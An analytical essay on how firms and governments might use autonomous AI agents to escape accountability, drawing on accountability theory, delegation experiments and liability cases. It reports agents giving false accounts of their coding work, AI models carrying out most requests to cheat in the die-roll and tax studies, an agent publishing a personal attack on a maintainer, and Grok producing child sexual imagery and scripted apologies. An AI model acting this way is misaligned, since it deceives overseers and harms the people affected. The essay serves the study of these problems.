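# Autonomous AI Agents as Accountability Sinks for Firms and Governments

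## Accountability sinks and AI agents

An accountability sink is an arrangement in which a decision harms people who cannot reach anyone able to explain or change it. Dan Davies, an economist and former banking regulator, coined the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), a book about large organisations whose decisions seem to be made by no one. Most of his examples, from airlines to bond markets, are old, and few depend on computers. Firms and governments have now begun to hand decisions to AI agents. An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and uses tools to pursue a goal someone has given it, without a person approving each step. When an agent's decision turns out badly, the organisation can disown it in a new way, by saying that the agent made the decision and denying that the organisation must answer for the result. People disagree about whether organisations will do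 this and whether the law would let them.

### What goes missing in a sink

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and he defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Answerability is the duty within this relationship to explain and justify a decision to those entitled to ask, and to face their judgement. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or undergo punishment for a harm, and an organisation can meet it without explaining anything.

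Bovens includes possible consequences in his definition of accountability because without them the actor is only providing information. Besides fines, these consequences can include a minister having to resign or a forum blocking or amending the decision. He also argues that transparency is not the same as accountability. An insurer, for example, could publish every step of its claims process and still not have to answer to anyone. Under his definition, the forum does not have to be the person who was harmed. A company may therefore fully satisfy its regulator while its customers face an accountability sink, unable to get an answer from anyone.

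*Accountability sinks*, on the blog 250bpm, quotes one of Davies's examples at length. In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol airport, outside Amsterdam, without the right import papers. Staff could not forward them to the customer in Athens, and nobody could correct the error or send the animals back. On the order of a Dutch government department, staff threw all 440 into an industrial shredder. KLM's management later called the order unethical and said the employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it, but still faulted them for an "assessment mistake". Davies observes that the only safeguard was a vague expectation that people working in a shed would disobey the government if the result looked grotesque enough.

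Davies's test for such cases, which Working Library's *Unaccountability machine* reproduces from his book, is that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The staff in the shed had an order and no authority to overrule it, so by this test they were not accountable for the decision. An accountability sink breaks the link that would let feedback from the people affected by a decision change how the system operates. In Davies's example, an airline passenger bumped from a flight complains to a gate attendant who can do nothing, asks for someone who can, and learns that company policy forbids it.

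Taken literally, the test implies that no one is accountable for what happened to the squirrels, since no one can change it now. It works better when applied to who had the power to change the decision at the time. The test also leaves out whether that person understood the reasons for the decision. A gate attendant may be able to recite the overbooking policy but not to rebook anyone, while a supervisor may be able to rebook the passenger without knowing why the computer picked her. A Working Library concludes that accountability requires both the power to change a decision and an understanding of what one is trying to accomplish by it.

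Davies does not think every sink is bad. He told Salon, in *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), that he set out to write about how terrible they were and then had "an attack of intellectual honesty". He argues that no modern economy can run on individuals taking personal responsibility for each decision, and that in a courtroom people want the judge to apply a written rule. In a post on his blog, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he adds that managers create some sinks on purpose, to protect themselves, while others result from making decisions at an industrial scale. An organisation can thus end up with a sink that nobody planned, which a search for incriminating memos will miss.

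### Two neighbouring ideas

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility for an accident can land on a human who had little control over an automated system. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that would have helped. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed human error. Elish grants that the operators made mistakes but objects that the blame stopped with them, although managers had ignored recurrent clogging and designers had built a control room that misled its users. *A Moral Agency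 Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that an accountable person needs both discretion and an aversion to punishment, and that a person in a crumple zone has only the aversion. Unlike a pure accountability sink, a crumple zone gives people harmed by the system someone to blame. But punishing that person leaves the system as it was, so an organisation can use a crumple zone and still keep its accountability sink.

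The responsibility gap is a claim about who deserves blame. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they control. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible when it works as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This division breaks down for machines that keep learning in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody else had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. His argument is weakest where he deliberately treats moral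 responsibility and legal liability together. Blame may well require control, but a duty to pay need not, and Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. A responsibility gap can therefore exist without an accountability sink, since the lift company might explain what happened, retrain the lift and compensate the executive even though nobody deserved blame. In the squirrel case there was a sink but no gap, because officials had written the order.

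### What an AI agent adds

In law, an agent is a person or company authorised to act for another. Computer scientists use the word differently and have not settled on a definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses four properties that a system may have to varying degrees: it can reach a goal without precise instructions, it affects the world with little human mediation, it acts as if pursuing an objective, and it plans over many steps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) singles out autonomy and also treats it as a matter of degree, so software that runs a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while software that acts independently may need a great deal.

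Suppose an insurer tells an AI agent to cut fraudulent payouts. The agent can read claim files, query outside databases, write to customers and change a claim's status. Overnight it suspends the claim of an honest customer whose kitchen has flooded.

Older claims software could have done the same by following a rule, such as holding every large claim in the first month of a policy. But a person would have written that rule, and a determined lawyer might find out who. The agent was instructed only to cut fraud. No person chose the criterion it used to suspend the customer, and nobody looked at her file before the suspension took effect. The gate attendant and the shed workers were powerless, but they were present, and one of them might have refused. *No One to Blame* (2026) makes a similar distinction between earlier AI systems, which carried out defined tasks within set boundaries, and agents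 whose behaviour "may no longer be fully controllable".

The insurer's agent may also have relied on a warning from a data vendor's agent, which had in turn queried a third company's agent. When agents trigger each other's behaviour, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), responsibility spreads over owners, users and designers and becomes hard to assign cleanly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that it may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". An essay at AIhub goes further, arguing that lawyers designed the usual way of finding fault for human agents, sequential decisions and traceable causes, and that with AI agents the failure becomes "everyone's and no one's". That is too strong for the flooded kitchen, because one company holds the claim file and owes the customer an answer under her policy, however many agents took part. *Agents of Chaos* also traces part of the problem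 to missing engineering, such as verifiable identities for agents, which developers (the organisations that build or train AI models and agents) could supply.

An AI agent can give reasons for a decision, whereas a clerk using older software could say only that the computer would not allow something. Asked about a suspension, an agent can write a courteous explanation, which may be false. The evidence so far comes from programming. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and colleagues, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where agents departed from what their users wanted. That is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims, starting from cases in which a user challenged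 the agent and it conceded the point. In one, the agent reported that it had fixed a database's set-up when its code discarded every instruction meant for that database. These are only the errors that someone caught, and programmers are well placed to catch them because they can run the code, whereas a policyholder has no such way to check an agent's explanation.

Even a true explanation from the agent would not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because the agent has no duty to the customer and she cannot impose consequences on it. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) propose that software agents should give accounts and demand them, and they expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it may face sanctions. They focus mainly on agents that answer to other agents or to people inside a shared system, so an insurer could adopt the whole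 design and still leave its customer with no person to call.

### Four questions about one suspended claim

"Who is responsible for the suspension?" runs together four questions, and each may have a different answer.

The harm can have several causes at once. The agent changed the status of the claim, a manager set the goal and gave the agent power over live claims, the developer shaped how it interprets "fraudulent", and the vendor's records may have been out of date. Davies illustrates this with the Challenger space shuttle, drawing on an argument from Bovens and Paul 't Hart. An investigator can trace the disaster to engineers who discounted warnings about rubber seals, to poor communication with NASA, to NASA's launch policy or to the politics of its budget, and the level they pick depends a good deal on whom they want to find responsible. A company that wants to disown an outcome will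 pick the level at which the software is the cause.

Answerability concerns who must explain an agent's decision. The natural candidate is the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work. But a duty to explain is of little use if the deployer's staff lack the information to do it. For example, a claims handler who has only the agent's own log can read it out but can't explain the decision any further.

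Liability concerns who must pay. The insurer might owe the customer money and then recover some of it from the developer under a contract the customer will never see.

Perhaps the handler can reverse the decision with one click, or perhaps only the fraud team can, and that team does not take calls. Under Davies's test, the accountable person is whoever can reverse the decision, who may not be the person whose job is to apologise.

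An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A handler who lifts the suspension without knowing its cause has helped this customer, but the agent may suspend the next honest claim. A cheque six months later neither explains the suspension nor undoes the months without a kitchen. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from earlier work on social accountability: redress (correcting the error), sanctions on those responsible, compensation, and a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Of these, only the guarantee depends on an explanation, because nobody can credibly promise to prevent what they do not understand. An insurer that pays every award against it is still running an accountability sink if its customers can reach nobody able to explain a suspension or lift it.

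Some argue that organisations will act through AI agents and disown the results, because agents let them keep the savings and pass on the blame. Others argue that the law already prevents this, because whoever deploys the software is liable for what it does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the second view, that people hold the firm to account, not its autopilot. It accepts much of this reasoning but objects that liability does not explain what would have kept the system from choosing a harmful shortcut. The two sides disagree about whether companies have in practice disowned their agents, for instance after the break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026, and whether investigators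 can trace an agent's act to a person able to explain it. They also disagree about how far the law reaches when no human intended a crime, when deployers are too poor or too hard to find to pay, and when governments deploy agents themselves. On remedies, those who trust the law tend to count a harm as answered once someone has paid for it. Their opponents reply that damages may only let organisations pay to avoid explaining themselves, and that people who cannot get an explanation or change a decision are losing their influence over the institutions that govern them.

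## The case that organisations will disown what their agents do

Firms and governments profit from some acts that nobody in them would order in writing. An insurer saves money whenever an honest claimant gives up, yet no manager would order staff to wear honest claimants down. With an AI agent, the manager can ask for lower payouts and never learn how the agent achieves them. If a customer with a flooded kitchen complains, she will struggle to prove that the manager's target led to her suspension, and the insurer can say that the agent suspended her. The forecast that organisations will disown their agents depends on four conditions: organisations gain from acts they would not openly order, agents let them set a goal without learning the means, outsiders can rarely prove the link from goal to act, and the agent can plausibly be blamed. These conditions can hold even when managers wish nobody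 harm and simply prefer not to ask what the agent does.

### The incentive as a formula

In money terms, an act is worth taking when

*G* > *q* × *L*

where *G* is what the organisation gains, *L* is what it loses if someone holds it to account (damages, fines, departing customers) and *q* is the chance that this happens. Suppose *G* is 2 million dollars and *L* is 10 million. At *q* = 0.3 the expected loss is 3 million, so the act does not pay. At *q* = 0.1 the expected loss is 1 million and the act does pay, although the law has not changed. The break-even point is *G*/*L*, here 0.2. To deter the act again at *q* = 0.1, a legislature would have to push *L* above 20 million.

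Before anyone holds the organisation to account, somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the organisation's instructions, and get a court, a regulator or the public to reject the excuse that the agent acted by itself. If the chance of noticing is 0.5, of making the connection 0.75 and of defeating the excuse 0.8, then *q* is 0.3. An agent might leave the harm just as visible but cut the chance of making the connection to 0.4 and of defeating the excuse to 0.5, which brings *q* down to 0.1. These numbers are invented, and the forecast depends on whether agents really lower these chances. The essay at AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and put off meaningful enforcement of its AI Act to 2027 and 2028. That would also lower *q*, but it would make every kind of AI system safer to misuse, including those with no autonomy.

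An organisation is made up of people with different incentives, but the formula treats it as a single decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on lower payouts collects part of *G* this year and may have changed jobs by the time *L* arrives, so she can gain from the act even when the company should expect to lose.

The calculation also changes because agents usually repeat what they do. Suppose the insurer's agent commits ten such acts, each with an independent 0.1 chance of coming to light. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If that case exposes the other nine, since all ten go back to the same instruction, the insurer stands to lose 100 million, which makes its expected loss 65 million against a gain of 20 million. If the victims don't find one another and every case stays separate, it expects to pay out only 10 million and comes out ahead.

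### Setting a goal without choosing the means

Most people don't lie even when lying would pay and carry no penalty, although the formula alone predicts they would. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one US cent per point reported, up to 60 cents in all. Anyone could have claimed ten sixes, but about 95% of those who reported their own rolls told the truth. The researchers attributed this to the discomfort of seeing oneself as a cheat or being seen as one, and suspected that delegating to a machine would reduce that discomfort.

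In one experiment, 597 participants were randomly assigned either to report for themselves or to have a machine report for them, using one of three ways of instructing it. The share who stayed honest fell as the instructions became less explicit.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
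| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three example datasets | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures for those who did.

The last row is the most striking, but part of the drop from 50% to 15% may reflect how finely the scale was divided. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so someone turning it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported rolls, which does not depend on that count, and their main findings held. The 75% for rules, which they had not expected, does not have this problem, so even people who had to spell out the lie lied more often when a machine would tell it.

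The result weakens when people give instructions in ordinary language, as they do with today's agents. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for dishonesty, close to the rate for explicit rules, and they asked for no more of it from a machine than from a human. In a second task, participants declared income subject to a 35% levy for the Red Cross. Those instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% among those instructing a human. So it matters a good deal whether managing an agent is more like writing instructions or turning a dial. A prompt that sets out how to assess a claim is a written instruction, but a quarterly payout target passed to the agent as a number seems much more like a dial setting.

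Human and AI intermediaries differed far more in how they responded to the instructions. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong helped less than banning misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, but an employer who would welcome the cheating has no reason to add that ban. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse.

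In a supplementary study, participants who could choose their intermediary after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company that chooses between two vendors' claims agents by comparing last year's savings may also favour a dishonest agent without noticing. If it keeps buying whichever agent saves the most, wrongful suspensions can result without anyone asking for them.

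Köbis and colleagues give some commercial cases that resemble their experiment, although its participants played for cents and had no lawyers or compliance department. Ride-sharing algorithms meant to maximise profit urged drivers to move to create artificial surge prices. Software for setting rents, which its seller advertised as a way to raise them at every opportunity, fixed prices illegally. A tool for writing reviews invented specific claims from its users' vague guidance. These cases support the premise that organisations gain from acts they would not openly order. They also suggest that *q* is not close to zero, since the review tool led to a sanction and the price fixing was discovered.

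### Agency laundering

A company can go further than not asking and use the agent to hide its part in the outcome. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering, after money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illicit cash into the takings of a legal business. Their example is a university department chair who wants to abolish an invented subject, phlogiston studies. She has the power to do it alone but fears angering the colleagues who teach it, so she gives the decision to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone. When people complain, she replies that the committee decided.

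Their definition has five conditions. The launderer is morally responsible for some domain. It ensures that a process, a person or another entity plays a causal part there. It credits that entity's actions with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. In doing so it obscures how far it caused the outcome itself, and so it fails to account adequately for events it is responsible for.

The insurer could meet all five. It is responsible for claims, it gives the agent power over them, and it tells customers that its fraud checks are objective. That hides the manager's target, and the customer never gets a proper account. But if the insurer wrote to the customer, "We set a target for cutting fraud, our agent suspended your claim in pursuit of it, and we were wrong", it would have delegated the decision without laundering. Rubel and colleagues similarly think that courts using software to estimate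 a defendant's risk can avoid laundering by making clear who is responsible for the system. Their clear case of laundering is Facebook's response to complaints about its automated advertising, after ProPublica reporters used the system in 2017 to buy an advertisement aimed at people with antisemitic affiliations.

The insurer may not know why its agent suspended a claim, whereas the department chair knew from the start what her committee would decide. Rubel and colleagues' first condition for moral responsibility is that a person be in a position to access the relevant facts, and the insurer might argue that it never met this condition. That argument fails if the insurer holds the agent's records and has not read them, because the condition requires only that the insurer could have accessed the facts. The argument is stronger where nobody could have predicted or inspected what the software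 did, as with Matthias's self-adjusting lift.

### Proving the link from goal to act

The customer still has to show that the target led to her suspension. *No One to Blame* argues that in some arrangements nobody could succeed at this kind of task, and calls the condition constitutive AI unaccountability. On this account, being accountable is a status, rather like being a company director. Institutions confer it on someone they expect to be able to play the actor's part in Bovens's relationship, which software cannot do. If no person in the arrangement holds the status either, there is nobody to hold accountable.

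The paper draws on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to sort the causes into nine categories, including long supply chains, opaque systems and commercial pressure. Some causes contribute to others. Every extra supplier brings its own trade secrets and documentation gaps, which make the whole system harder to understand, and gives each company another party to blame. One interviewee said it was hard to tell whether an algorithm had "learned a behavior on its own" or the organisation had intervened. The customer would need to establish which of these had happened.

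The paper turns its categories into 20 questions, applies them to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents, and finds 17 of the 20 conditions. Its main incident concerns Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used code library. After he rejected a contribution from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent had a blog, accounts on two other sites and a persona that passed for human, while the person who ran it remained unidentified for more than a week. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

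"However hard they tried" overstates the paper's claim. The paper accepts that accountability becomes possible again once the arrangement changes, and some changes would be simple, such as requiring a name behind every agent. The OpenClaw operator was also an anonymous individual, whereas the insurer's name is on the policy, so the customer knows whom to sue but has difficulty finding out what happened inside the company. The paper has weaker evidence that organisations exploit unaccountability on purpose, an idea it takes from earlier work by Vesa and Tienari. It counts 27 passages in the literature but only 4 in the interviews that describe people presenting AI as inevitable or beyond control to escape scrutiny. The count doesn't measure how common the practice is, but the scholars had more to say about it than the people who build and study these systems. Interviewees did talk about firms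 putting speed and profit first (20 passages) and about shifting blame, for instance through disclaimers and terms of service (13).

Köbis and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that delegating to machines leaves more evidence than delegating to people. A manager can hint at a goal to a subordinate over lunch, but she has to give it to an agent in a form that a computer can store. The customer can't read those records, but a court can order the insurer to produce them, and a target of "cut payouts by 5%" in the agent's instructions would be awkward to explain. Whether agents make the link harder to prove thus depends on what records companies keep and who can force them to hand those records over.

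### The agent as culprit

People do blame AI systems, and they blame them most in the situation the forecast describes. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money, then rate the blame due to the system and its user from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the system chose to hack, the system's blame averaged 73.7 and the user's 49.7. When the user had asked for the hacking as well, the user's score rose to 86.7 and the system's fell to 47.4. The blame shifted according to whether the user had specified the means, and it barely changed further when the system chose its own goal as well as the means.

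Together with the die-roll experiments, this is the best support for the forecast. People cheat more when they don't have to ask for it explicitly, and observers blame them less when they haven't asked explicitly. When the story also included the system's developer, participants assigned a smaller causal role to the user but not to the AI. A deployer that bought its agent from someone else can therefore also blame the developer.

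A score of 49.7 is still far from clearing the user of blame, though. The user in the story was also an ordinary person with a harmless request, whereas an insurer sets the target, keeps the savings and owes its customer a duty under her policy. Carro and Lagnado describe the earlier evidence as mixed. In a farming scenario from one study they cite, by Stuart and Kneer, people assigned less blame to a robot than to a human or a corporation that made the same decision.

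Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist at Johns Hopkins Hospital, worries that legal personhood for AI could help people disown what their agents do. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), he describes "responsibility laundering", in which people say, "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it." He thinks personhood would create actors whose harms everyone has to deal with but nobody is to blame for. An agent can simulate regret, he argues, but it cannot repair the damage. He proposes instead that every agent have a limited written authority, granted by a publicly named person who can switch it off. That person would remain answerable even when the agent exceeds its limits. His warning against personhood has little immediate application, since American states are already drafting laws to forbid it. However, the excuse works without any change in the law,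 as newspapers showed in January 2026 when they reported a chatbot's text as if it were a company's statement.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its replies publicly on X. On 28 December 2025, at a user's request, it generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) documents that somebody then asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note", and it produced one that included an assurance that xAI was reviewing the matter. When asked for "a defiant non-apology", it produced one that dismissed the image as "just pixels", and neither text came from anyone at xAI.

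Several news outlets reported the remorseful version of Grok's response. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026) that xAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment, then quoted the chatbot's apology. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* presented the chatbot's replies as an admission by the company, although the article mentioned that a user had demanded the apology. According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, Newsweek's headline also said Grok had apologised, and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. The essay adds that when Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." Reuters later changed its headline and added to its report. Techdirt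 found no evidence that xAI was fixing anything, and cites Wired's count, made the following Tuesday, of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress that Grok published in under five minutes.

The episode is weaker evidence for the forecast than it first appears. Grok was answering users' requests one at a time and was barely an agent in the sense used here. Nothing suggests that xAI planned the apology, which a stranger had prompted. The company said almost nothing and journalists quoted the chatbot instead, so this was the unplanned kind of sink that Davies describes. It also gave xAI little protection from anyone with legal powers. Within days, French ministers had announced an investigation and the Indian government had demanded a report within 72 hours. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that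 two state attorneys general were suing several of Musk's companies in November 2026.

xAI has blamed users in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man who, it alleges, used Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. At the same time, xAI was defending a claim at the High Court in London about whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. A user is a far more useful defendant than a chatbot because a person can be sued and ordered to pay.

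### Committees, consultants and older software

Organisations had ways of avoiding blame long before they had AI agents. Department chairs have used committees, other managers hire consultants to recommend the cuts they already want, and clerks have blamed the computer for decades. Delegating to people can also make the person delegating less generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose someone else to decide how much to give away. They tended to choose whoever would give least, and donations fell. The same paper found that delegating to artificial agents can have the opposite effect in a game where group members risk losing what they have kept unless they jointly contribute enough. Players of that game do better when everyone cooperates, while participants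 in die-rolling experiments did better by cheating, so delegation may simply strengthen whatever behaviour the payoffs reward.

Agents remove some of the obstacles that committees and older software present. Any member of a committee might refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, most human intermediaries disobeyed when told to cheat fully. The chair also had to find colleagues who shared her aim, while a manager with an agent needs no accomplices. Older software can't refuse either, but having to write out a rule for it kept about three-quarters of participants in the die-rolling task honest.

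The low price of agents may matter as much as their obedience. A company will pay for a consultant's report to justify closing a factory, but not to justify delaying a single kitchen claim. It can afford to put an agent between itself and every claim it handles. Köbis and colleagues point out that this alone would increase the number of dishonest acts, even if people were no more inclined to request them from machines than from other people.

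Agents are worse scapegoats than people. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their story, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. The study did not test a human boss with a human subordinate, so the comparison with a real company is indirect. Still, it suggests that a consultant would serve an executive better than an agent if the executive wants someone else to take the blame for one conspicuous disaster. An agent is more useful for thousands of small decisions, where nobody would pay a consultant to take the blame and each customer loses too little to hire a lawyer.

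## The case that the law already binds deployers

When Grok "apologised", some newspapers accepted the chatbot's words in place of the company's. A civil court, however, has to decide which person or company must pay for a harm or put it right. If an insurer's agent wrongly suspends a customer's claim, a judge cannot order the agent to pay her, so either the insurer pays or she bears the loss. People who trust the law argue that existing rules on contracts, negligence and defective products nearly always put the loss on the company that deployed the agent, and that judges can apply them without a theory of machine minds. Their argument is strong for contracts and for what companies tell the public. It is weaker when an agent harms a stranger in a way that nobody planned. Criminal law raises a separate difficulty because most crimes require a guilty mind.

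### Software as an instrument

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of court-made law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Judges do not have to follow it but often do. A legal agent must be able to hold rights and owe duties, which a company can do and a computer program cannot. The Restatement therefore treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. If the insurer's AI agent suspends a claim, the insurer has legally suspended it, and a court cannot divide the blame between the two.

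Some defenders of existing law go further and argue that companies lose a defence when they replace human staff with AI agents. Under the rule of vicarious liability reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment". If a claims handler recognises his ex-wife's name and suspends her claim out of spite, the insurer can reply that he acted for personal reasons, and it may escape liability. An AI agent has no personal reasons to act on, and it can reach the claim files only because the insurer connected it to them, so it makes no sense to say that such a tool acted outside its job.

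Treating an agent as a tool does remove the company's excuse, but it also gives the company a possible defence. Under vicarious liability, an insurer is liable when its claims handler carelessly misreads a file, even if it trained and supervised him perfectly. A tool cannot be careless, so this rule does not apply to it. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning is not negligent, and an insurer might argue the same when a well-tested agent makes a mistake. A customer who cannot rely on a contract would then have to show that the insurer itself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the software.

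Courts could remove this difference by treating AI agents like employees. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened a working group on such questions, made up of lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the group briefly considered borrowing rules from agency law, then decided to focus on contract and negligence.

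### Contracts that software makes

A company that breaks a contract is usually liable however careful it was, so the difference between tools and employees matters much less in contract law. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without an individual reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms. If the insurer's agent offers a customer 18,000 dollars for her flooded kitchen and she accepts, the insurer cannot get out of the deal by showing that no employee saw the offer. The drafters' official comment explains that such a program is a tool, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind software that follows preset instructions,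 and expected that courts might have to adapt the rules if programs came to act autonomously.

Singapore's highest court faced a version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which IMDA discusses. After a glitch at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. A contract can fail if one side makes a mistake and the other side knows it, so the judges had to decide what the owner of a program knows. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program, found that he knew of no mistake and held that the trades were binding. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have thought they were a gross error.

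The majority's test suits a program that always does what its author wrote. An AI agent may make a deal that no programmer ever considered, and the Singapore working group warned that companies might disclaim such a deal by arguing that the agent behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting judge's test would prevent that, because it does not depend on what anyone had in mind beforehand. But it would also make deals less certain, since a court could later undo any that looked commercially unreasonable.

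An agent may also make a promise the company has forbidden. The doctrine of apparent authority protects outsiders who rely on appearances the company created. Under the definition in Open Casebook, the outsider must reasonably believe that an "agent or other actor" has authority, and that belief must trace back to something the company did. Suppose the insurer lets its agent sign letters as "your claims team", and the agent promises, against its instructions, to pay for a hotel during the repairs. The customer has a good argument that the insurer must pay, because the promise came in a letter from her insurer and she never saw the instructions.

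The argument works by analogy, since judges developed apparent authority for people, although the words "or other actor" leave them some room to apply it to software. It fits software better than actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believed its principal wanted. With apparent authority, only the customer's beliefs count. She would lose if her belief was unreasonable, for instance if the agent had promised her a million dollars for a stained carpet, or if the insurer had told her plainly that only a named employee could approve payments.

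### Courts that have heard the excuse

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, which ruled this out. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

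The case is famous for the argument that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the airline may never have made in those words. Air Canada submitted that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity. Later accounts attribute the phrase to the airline itself. They include the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis for Californian legislators, and The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by the technology chief of Singapore's GovTech agency. The best-known example of a company disowning its software is therefore weaker evidence of companies' intentions than it looks.

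Rivers concluded that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot. He treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on the statement. Air Canada had told him nothing about how its chatbot worked, but he still found a lack of care because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also accepted Moffatt's figure for the discounted fare because Air Canada knew the real figure and had not produced it. Judges who reason this way can hold a company's failure to provide evidence against it.

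The ruling has limits as a precedent. A small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts, and Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without supplying them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

In April 2025 the chatbot on a German beauty clinic's website said that the two doctors in charge, known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not. A consumer association sued, and the clinic argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers because it worked autonomously from statistical probabilities. The clinic added that nobody could tell whether the wording of the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defence on 12 May 2026 because the clinic had chosen to run the chatbot and had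 set the limits within which it answered. The clinic had also shown that it controlled the chatbot when, after the complaint, it stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter.

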